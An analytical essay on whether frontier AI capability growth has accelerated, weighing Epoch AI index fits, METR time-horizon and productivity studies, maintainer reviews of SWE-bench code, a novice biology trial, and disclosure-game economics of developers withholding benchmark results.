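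It then fitted eight curves to each measure, ordered here from the slowest implied growth to the fastest:

| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant rate |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | a jump and a new rate when reasoning models arrive |
| Line with at most one break | – | the rate may change once, at any date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | very gentle acceleration |
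| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | the rate rises steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | the rate rises, with an adjustable bend |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | the rate grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | infinite at a fixed date |

A flexible curve will nearly always match past data better than a rigid one, even when its extra bends only fit noise, so Epoch AI tested each curve on later data. It fitted the curve to models released before a cut-off, used it to predict those released afterwards, then moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated the process. The main score was the typical error over the six months after the cut-off. The conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, one of which filled in the days between record-setting models so that more frequent releases would not look like faster progress.

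On the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On any one measure, though, several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but it doesn't show clearly whether progress sped up once or was still speeding up. It also can't isolate the cause, because heavier reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and extra computation when answering all arrived within a few months of one another.

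The exception was WeirdML V2, which allows five attempts and no tools. A single straight line, with no acceleration, predicted its results best. Epoch AI says this may be because the test conditions are unusual or because only about a year of WeirdML results came from before reasoning models. With so short a baseline, even a real change of slope would be hard to detect, so the result is only weak evidence against a general speed-up.

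Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, fields that developers deliberately target and where a computer can check the answer. Its result applies to that kind of work from 2023 to early 2026.

### The slope of the index up to August 2026

Epoch AI repeated the ECI analysis with data to August 2026. Record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, gained about 6 points a year. From o1-mini in September 2024 onward, record-setting reasoning models gained 14 points a year. The trend line for reasoning models also starts about 4.7 points above the older one, a gap that the older trend would have needed almost nine months to cover.

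An earlier Epoch AI estimate, using models up to December 2025, found similar slopes of 8 and 15 points but placed the change in April 2024. Its 90% interval for the date ended in August, before anyone had released a reasoning model, which seems to count against the idea that reasoning models caused the change. But the date is probably too early because the method required the two trend lines to meet. Without a jump between them, the steeper line had to start earlier to reach o1's score.

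Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on 9 June 2026, and no model that Epoch AI listed up to 13 August beat it. By then the trend line had risen to 164.5, but the shortfall was still within the 90% range Epoch AI gives for the next record. Two months without a new record is too short a time to tell a slowdown from an ordinary gap between releases.

### Why GPT-5 disappointed

GPT-5's score of 150 on the index was in line with the trend when it was released in August 2025, although its reception is the most famous evidence for a plateau. Epoch AI's trend line passes through 150.07 on the release date.

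Part of the disappointment came from informed readers' high expectations. Under tdo's post, one commenter called the 25-minute horizon strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of runaway progress that projected a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of that year. Another noted that the best SWE-bench score was about 75%, while the scenario projected 85% by the end of the month. Greenblatt had thought there were reasonable arguments for a 50% horizon of eight hours by then. GPT-5 was evidence against those forecasts, but a model can fall well short of a forecast of explosive growth and still be on a trend of fast growth.

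The name also invited a comparison with GPT-4, and on that comparison the step was large. In the older version of the index, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 gained 7 points on its predecessor and GPT-5 gained 24 on GPT-4. Customers had already received most of those points in instalments:

| OpenAI model | Release | ECI | Gain on the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 2.6 |
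| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 13.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 2.9 |

For someone who had been using o3, the gain was about an eighth of the gain from GPT-4. Between September 2024 and June 2026, thirteen reasoning models set a new record, one every 53 days on average, with an average gain of 2.2 points. Epoch AI's uncertainty about a single model's score is usually about that large. If Epoch AI can't reliably distinguish one record from the next using the index, it is unsurprising that users couldn't either. Over a year, such gains still add up to 14 points.

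### Longer tasks, and too few of them

METR found in its 2025 paper that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt, writing just after GPT-5, estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts it at about 3.6 months for recent frontier models. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

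The estimates became much less precise as they grew. The first five rows below come from METR data that Epoch AI republished. The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and is based on a larger set of tasks.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | METR's interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 9 to 34 minutes |
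| o1 | December 2024 | 39 minutes | 18 to 84 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 1.1 to 4.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The top of the interval is four times the bottom for GPT-5 and more than twelve times the bottom for Opus 4.6. To find the length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it had few left. Cotra adds that METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the lengths of the very long tasks were more often guesses.

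Longer tasks are expensive to make. The longest in METR's suite took about 30 hours, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Timing four engineers on one 40-hour task would take 160 hours of skilled labour, and some of the engineers would probably fail. METR had already enlarged its suite once, in January 2026, when it re-estimated 14 models. Most of the new horizons lay within the old intervals (METR, 2026).

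Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the next revision on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…*. They added tasks estimated to take humans far longer than the old ones. The exponential trend continued on the new suite, and Faisal reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. In January, Cotra had expected the record to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, and had given a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

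Kinniment and colleagues also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and models did much worse on them. Models had to design new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the 2024 essay on whether progress was slowing, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the failures. There are no earlier results to compare these with, so the tasks provide little evidence of how fast models' judgement is improving.

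The doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times and the failed human attempts that METR leaves out. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between engineers would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best engineers, a possible bias that remains untested, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true trend would be faster than the published one.

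### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Public tests lag behind what developers have in-house. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main attempt by outsiders to examine in-house progress. Anthropic gave METR training metrics, computation figures, benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. The published case rests on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, which is the source of the estimate that progress there has roughly doubled. The two main summaries disagree about the baseline. Cotra compares the year to October 2026 with the previous twelve months, while Mowshowitz gives a longer period.

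The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to respond if progress runs at twice the fastest earlier sustained rate and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who had no part in the assessment, concluded from its public version that Anthropic had already met it.

Readers can check only a small part of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR reports that it removed a majority of the evidence the investigators found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing parts include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the recent speed-up. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers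 on both sides were very unsure how to combine it. That candour makes the report more credible, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment that AI caused most of the speed-up.

Cotra offers an outside check on whether the attribution is plausible. Capability depends on training computation as well as methods, so for AI assistance to double overall progress, methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times. Allowing for discoveries that get harder to make, she estimates that labour must rise roughly tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because her estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and people judge their own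 speed-up poorly.

The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) criticized METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and redrew it without trend lines, then with only public models, then with only the Opus models. dprkay thought METR's lines strongly shaped how readers saw the data, and that the points were clear enough without them. METR's recent slope is 29 points a year, but a sudden jump with Claude Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, also fits the points quite well.

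Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one step at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they keep climbing steeply after the step. dprkay accepts that point but still finds a smaller acceleration than METR does. The graph is therefore stronger evidence that Anthropic's pace has increased than that it has doubled.

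### One speed-up per developer

nostalgebraist's argument, that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once at different dates, would make METR's finding true of Anthropic and misleading about the field. A developer that adopts a method a year after its rival will improve unusually fast while it catches up. Epoch AI's scores for individual models allow a rough test:

| Developer | First and last model | Period | ECI points per year |
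|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to o1 | May to December 2024 | 23 |
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5 | December 2024 to August 2025 | 11 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2025 to July 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.1 | June 2024 to August 2025 | 13 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1 to Opus 5 | August 2025 to July 2026 | 18 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.1 to Fable 5 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 21 |

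The pattern is close to what nostalgebraist describes. OpenAI's models improved rapidly in 2024 and then at about half that rate, while Anthropic's rapid improvement came a year later. Of the thirteen records that reasoning models had set by June 2026, OpenAI held ten, Google two and Anthropic only the most recent. Most of Anthropic's acceleration took place below the frontier, so it could be real without steepening Epoch AI's trend line.

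These rates are rough because each score is uncertain by a few points and the periods are short. The two Anthropic rows that start with Opus 4.1 also show how much the choice of final model matters. Epoch AI's list leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld in April. If it was about as capable as Fable 5, the true frontier that month was roughly three points above the trend.

Data from after August are harder to reconcile with each developer having sped up only once. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 on Anthropic's version of the index, about eight points above where Epoch AI's line would be in mid-November 2026. That would mean OpenAI had sped up again. However, METR's researchers saw no recent break in Epoch AI's own index. The gap may instead come from the two versions diverging for the highest-scoring models, although they agree to within about two points on older ones.

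The next year should settle more of this, because Anthropic now has the leading public model and is no longer catching up with anyone. If Anthropic's slope falls back towards 14 points a year, nostalgebraist was right, but if it stays near 29, a late start with reinforcement learning cannot be the explanation.

### Scales without a natural unit

All of these comparisons depend on a point being worth the same everywhere on the index, which Lewis (2026) disputes in *General capability*. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody has shown that the step from 130 to 140 on a capability index is as large as the step from 140 to 150. If three models released a year apart score 130, 140 and 150, progress looks steady. Relabelling those scores 0, 10 and 30 keeps the models in the same order but makes progress appear to accelerate. Lewis concludes that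 there is no scale to support claims about exponential growth, walls or big leaps.

The objection is right that no particular scale is required, but the choice of scale affects some findings more than others. The jump in 2024 appears on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and the best model without reasoning reached about the same level only with GPT-4.5 in February 2025, a lead of five months whatever the scale. The difference between the later slopes of 6 and 14 points does depend on the scale. Stretching the scale below about 137 to more than double its length would make the slopes equal, but there would have to be a reason for putting the change exactly there.

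Index points have a meaning relative to the tests. Adding one unit of ability in the formula multiplies a model's odds of success on a question by e^a, whatever its starting ability. The formula doesn't measure how much that gain matters outside the tests.

Nguyen and Fithian found that time horizons have the kind of irregularity Lewis has in mind. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time it takes a human, instead of assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

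The flat stretch does not account for the trend. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly, without converting it into minutes, the curve was almost identical to METR's published one. METR had in effect plotted ability, with somewhat wrong time labels in the middle. They also point out that the fit doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't assume exponential growth. Their warning is about the future, because no one knows whether difficulty rises evenly over tasks that take a week or a month.

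Another worry is that the ECI and the time horizon agree because they share a flaw. They use the same formula, but that alone doesn't produce acceleration, since Epoch AI applied it to WeirdML V2 and got a straight line. Both also rely mostly on well-specified problems with checkable answers, where contamination or cheating could raise both measures at once. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be. A better check would be to repeat METR's judgement tasks on each new generation of models, with the November 2026 results as the first data point.

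## Whether higher scores have meant more useful work

Little paid work resembles the tidy problems used in the Epoch index and METR's time horizon. To find out what models contribute to real jobs, researchers have timed people with and without AI, shown models' code to the people who would decide whether to accept it, and asked workers what they gain from AI. Each study measures how useful particular models were at one date, so it can't show whether progress has slowed unless someone repeats it with newer models, which has proved hard to do.

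### Experienced programmers with and without AI

The best-known study is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. Each programmer listed real jobs the project needed, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on each job. Setting the list of jobs beforehand mattered because AI makes it easy to write longer code or split one job into several, and either would inflate a count of output.

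The programmers completed 246 jobs, averaging two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured the relative change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The programmers took 19% longer with AI than without it. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were also wrong, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%.

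Becker and colleagues used screen recordings, interviews and project records to examine 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five and against six, and the rest remained unclear. They warn that many of the likely causes are specific to the setting, in which experts worked on mature code they knew well. Earlier experiments with simple, self-contained exercises had found large time savings, 56% in one case. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about beginners or new projects. The programmers' mistaken belief matters beyond this study because most later productivity figures are self-reported.

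### Why METR no longer trusts the design

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers, 47 new ones and more than 800 jobs. It published the results the following February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten of the same people, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
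| 47 new recruits, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

AI had clearly slowed the returning programmers down at first, but it probably sped them up in the later trial. Neither of the later results rules out zero effect, though, and METR considers both unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some jobs for the same reason. One said they avoided jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

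In an invented example, a programmer has ten jobs that each take four hours by hand. AI saves no time on six of them and cuts the other four to one hour each, so the total falls from 40 hours to 28, a saving of 30%. If the programmer keeps three of the four jobs that AI speeds up out of the trial, the remaining seven take 28 hours by hand and 25 with AI. The trial then measures a saving of 11% rather than 30%.

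METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people choosier. Some programmers did other things while an AI agent worked, so they could no longer say how long a job had taken.

The missing jobs bias the estimate towards a smaller saving, but nobody knows by how much. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% by assuming deliberately generous gains on the missing work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further than the raw numbers and describes a "material acceleration" from newer models. AI probably helped these programmers more in late 2025 than in early 2025, but any particular percentage would be a guess.

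METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials, or assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. The second option would make recruitment even harder. Trials need people who are willing to work without AI, and fewer people are willing when they value it more. Reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it helps, but the evidence is weak because the programmers studied in early 2025 also liked a tool that was slowing them down.

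### Code that passes the tests but not the review

SWE-bench grades a model's code by running the project's tests. In a real project, the maintainers responsible for the code also read each change and decide whether to merge it. METR (2026) added this step in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects judged 296 AI-written changes without knowing the source of each one. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025.

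Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68%. To allow for this, METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after the correction, acceptance averaged 24 percentage points below the test score, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

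METR also converted both measures into 50% time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automated tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

These horizons come from different tasks than METR's main series, and SWE-bench tasks vary too little in length to give precise figures, so METR trusts only the large gap between the columns. It also doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. They had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their changes after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. Contamination is a separate problem with SWE-bench scores, and maintainers'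 reviews don't remove it.

### Whether the maintainers' decisions show a plateau

The right-hand column hardly rises after early 2025. A widely discussed blog post, Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?*, concluded from the same study that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared three descriptions of the five acceptance rates: a steady rise, a single step up in late 2024, and no change. It fitted each description to four models and used it to predict the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. The root-mean-square errors were 11.4 percentage points for the rise, 10.8 for the step and 10.0 for no change.

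The winning description, "no change", implies that even the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet never happened, although METR calls it large and the post itself points it out in the chart. A test that misses a step of that size can't rule out gradual improvement. Five data points are too few, and each rests on 95 tasks, so chance alone could move a model's rate by about ten percentage points in either direction. GPT-5, the only OpenAI model, also comes near the end of the series and pulls the trend down. METR found its code quality much weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

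METR's finding about the trend is not robust either. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only the leading model at each date is counted. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test scores.

The reasons for rejection show progress that the overall acceptance rate mostly misses. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, acceptance barely changed, but many failures shifted from code that didn't pass the tests to working code that was badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality.

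None of this applies to models released after September 2025, including the November models that Willison says became reliable enough for daily use. The post mentions reports of a later improvement but says people had made similar claims throughout 2025. Those earlier claims are a fair reason to repeat the study, but they aren't evidence that the newer models failed to improve.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

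Programming is a favourable case for AI, partly because all the work is done on a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested hands-on laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to have access to frontier models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Between June and August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks modelled on making a virus, with no human guidance.

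Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Chance could easily explain that difference. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

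So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The team had planned for completion rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of finding a significant difference if AI doubled the odds of success. A larger share of the AI group reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, which suggests a smaller benefit. The finding of "no significant difference" therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible.

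The trial offers little more than a baseline for later models. Participants mostly used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only two weeks before the trial ended. Some obstacles came from the models' mistakes, including wrong DNA sequences, which newer models may well avoid. Others came from how people used the models. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, people who used AI more did no better, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. A more capable model does not automatically teach someone to handle cells. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate of what frontier models can do.

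### Reported gains and finished tasks

Most of the figures for 2026 are self-reported. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and distinguished speed, which is how much faster AI makes the tasks a person now does, from value, which is how much more the person's work is worth. A researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day has gained a lot of speed, but little value if the project never needed the chart. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed and a 1.4-fold to twofold gain in value, depending on how the question was worded.

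Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3-fold, during the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be correct, but the discrepancy is a reason to discount the 2026 figure as well. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and judged both claims exaggerated.

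Anthropic's staff reported a larger gain, about fourfold, in the system card released with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. METR notes that it and Anthropic both advised great caution in their reports. Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa argued in a July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, even this count implies a gain of more than twofold for individual researchers.

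OpenAI measured something closer to finished work. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published that November, the company estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results by the time a person would need:

| Human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
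| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A completion rate can be roughly converted into a productivity gain. If finished tasks take none of the researcher's time and failed ones give no help, then at a 46% completion rate the researcher still has to do 54% of the work, and gets through everything 1/0.54 = 1.9 times as fast. At 23%, the gain is only 1.3-fold. A fourfold gain would require agents to complete 75% of the work. Time spent writing instructions and checking results would lower these figures, and useful fragments from failed attempts would raise them. OpenAI's October rate therefore fits a twofold gain better than a fourfold one.

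Fitting METR's curve to each month's pair of figures in the same table gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. On METR's tidier tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. The horizon on OpenAI's everyday work is therefore much shorter, but it doubled in about five months, which is similar to the pace on METR's tests. This estimate is very rough because it uses only two dates and two bands. Still, it suggests that test scores exaggerated how much work agents could take over but correctly showed that they were improving fast.

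OpenAI is measuring its own product, and the average success rate depends on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Moving a tenth of all tasks from the harder kind to the easier would raise the average by more than five percentage points, even if the agents didn't improve. The work can also be expensive, with the heaviest users running up bills of as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

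METR took cost into account in its study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Interviews with leading contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of skilled work, worth roughly $2,500. METR then set agents to improve the March 2026 record. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared on retesting. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from 2026, made real improvements, though the total was small compared with what people had contributed. Once the budget passed about $3,000, spending it on human labour would have produced more progress.

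### Counting discoveries

If AI greatly speeds up research, discoveries should arrive faster. *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, an August 2026 note by Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR, looks for this in public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. This approach avoids two of the problems above because it doesn't rely on volunteers willing to give up AI or on people's estimates of their own productivity.

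A count of AI-assisted discoveries has no comparison group, so a rise could come from more people searching, more computing power or more eager publicity. METR's NanoGPT study points out that reports of AI-assisted advances favour successes and seldom include how much human effort went into them. The count also lags behind the models' ability, because a discovery takes time to make, check and publish. A count that ends in August 2026 is little evidence of what the models of that autumn can do. Pachocki attributes groundbreaking results in mathematics to one of those models.

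### Why usefulness can lag and then jump

Narayanan and colleagues' gap between capability and reliability follows from simple arithmetic. If a job has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, and one uncorrected mistake spoils the result, then:

P(whole job succeeds) = pⁿ

If a model succeeds at each step of a 20-step job 95% of the time, it completes the whole job 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Raising the per-step rate to 99% raises completion to 82%, so someone who hands over the job would see it fail about one time in five instead of two in three. On a benchmark that tests single steps, the same improvement is only four points, and it appears just as the benchmark approaches saturation.

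Real steps are not independent, and a model that notices a mistake can often repair it. If a model gets 95% of steps right and a better scaffold lets it catch and fix four out of five mistakes, only 1% of steps fail, and its success rate on a 20-step job rises from 36% to 82% with no change to the model. A jump in usefulness may therefore come as much from the scaffold as from training.

Jumps also occur when improvement is perfectly steady. In this invented case, the share of steps that go wrong halves every year:

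| Year | Success per step | 20-step job | 100-step job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 12% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 98.75% | 78% | 28% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 88% | 53% |

A firm that needs a 75% success rate would delegate none of its 20-step jobs for three years, then all of them in the fourth, when the score per step rose by only 1.25 points. A firm with the same requirement but 100-step jobs would still delegate none in the fifth year.

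## Why developers might overstate, withhold or understate results

OpenAI estimated its own agents' success rates, Anthropic counted its own engineers' code, and each company plotted its own loss curve. In March 2025 Dean Valentine, whose security start-up had got little out of the newest models, argued that nobody should expect companies to report such figures honestly. He said the founders of AI companies believe they are racing to control humanity's future. People who believe that have a strong motive to exaggerate, or to publish only the flattering results, because good scores bring investment, talented staff and prestige. Valentine also saw almost no risk of punishment, writing that nobody had ever been sued or convicted for training a model on a public test and then reporting the score.

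He suspected that dishonesty explained part of the rise in scores but not all of it. His argument can't establish more than that, because it shows only that developers had a motive to be dishonest, not that they were. It also leaves out the people who might expose an exaggeration, and the times when a developer would rather look weak. Exaggeration would hide a slowdown only if it grew over time. If every developer always added five points to every score, the rate of improvement would still be right.

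### When silence counts as bad news

A developer that invents a score risks being caught, since anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Leaving out a bad score is safer. Economists have a theory of when withholding results works. In its simplest version, a seller knows how good its product is and can publish the true result or stay silent, but can't lie.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in an article of the same year, showed that sellers gain nothing by withholding a result if buyers know they have one and could check it once published. Suppose that product quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If nobody published, buyers would pay 0.5. Sellers above 0.5 would then publish to get a better price, leaving the silent sellers' products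 worth 0.25 on average. Once buyers paid only 0.25 for those products, sellers above 0.25 would publish too, and the average of the rest would fall to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst seller has nothing to gain by publishing. Buyers who understand this assume from the start that a silent seller has the worst possible product. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, teaches the same argument using the example of students who choose whether to reveal their grades.

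In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye dropped the condition that every seller is known to have a result. In his model some sellers have none and can't prove it, so a seller with a bad result can pass for one that never ran the test. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) traces the failure of unravelling in several later models to the same cause.

Jiang (2025), in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes, gives the equation that determines which results stay hidden:

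p(μ − y) = (1 − p) × ∫ F(x) dx, taken from the lowest quality up to y

- p is the share of sellers that have no result.
- μ is the average quality of all products.
- F(x) is the share of products with quality below x.
- y is the threshold. Sellers publish results above it and hide results below it.

When quality is uniform on 0 to 1, μ is 0.5 and the integral is y²/2. The solution is then short:

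y = √p / (1 + √p)

If half the sellers have a result, p is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.41. The products of the half without a result average 0.5. Another 21% of sellers (0.5 × 0.41) hide results that average 0.21. Together, these silent sellers' products average 0.41, so buyers pay that much for them, and a seller whose result is exactly 0.41 earns the same by disclosing it or staying silent. If 90% of sellers have a result, the threshold drops to 0.24.

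| Share of sellers with a result | They hide results below | Chance that a silent seller is hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, sellers hide fewer results, but any particular silence becomes more suspicious.

Disclosure also depends on how buyers interpret silence. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full disclosure can survive even in Dye's setting, as one of several possible outcomes, if buyers always assume the worst about silent sellers, which would be unfair to those that had no result. In practice, people seem to be too trusting instead. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had players with private information decide whether to share it with others. The players shared good news and withheld bad news, and many recipients were not suspicious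 enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

### A missing benchmark in a launch table

A developer usually announces a new model with a table of benchmark scores, often alongside its rivals' scores. A missing score is stronger evidence of a poor result when the developer is more likely to have run the test. Frontier developers employ teams to run evaluations, so for a well-known benchmark that is cheap to run, the probability must be close to that in the bottom row of the table above. If a developer reported that benchmark for its previous model, and its rivals still report it, the omission is most likely due to a disappointing score. A missing score on a new, obscure or expensive benchmark is only weak evidence of a poor result.

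Even when a gap is suspicious, the missing score could be higher than the last model's, because frontier models tend to improve. At 90%, a reader's best estimate is 0.24, near the bottom quarter of what seemed plausible for that model beforehand. A gap can also have an innocent explanation, since developers drop saturated benchmarks, but in that case rivals tend to drop them at about the same time.

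Dye's seller has at most one result, whereas a developer may have hundreds. Hyun Song Shin (2003) studied a closer case, in which the seller holds many pieces of evidence and may show any selection of them. A developer might run 40 benchmarks, beat the leading rival on 20, and show 12 of those wins in its launch table. Every number would be true, but a reader who counts wins would conclude that the model is better across the board when it is only level with its rival. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) opens with a similar situation, a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one particular model costs less over its lifetime, and a sensible buyer would ask which comparisons the chart leaves out.

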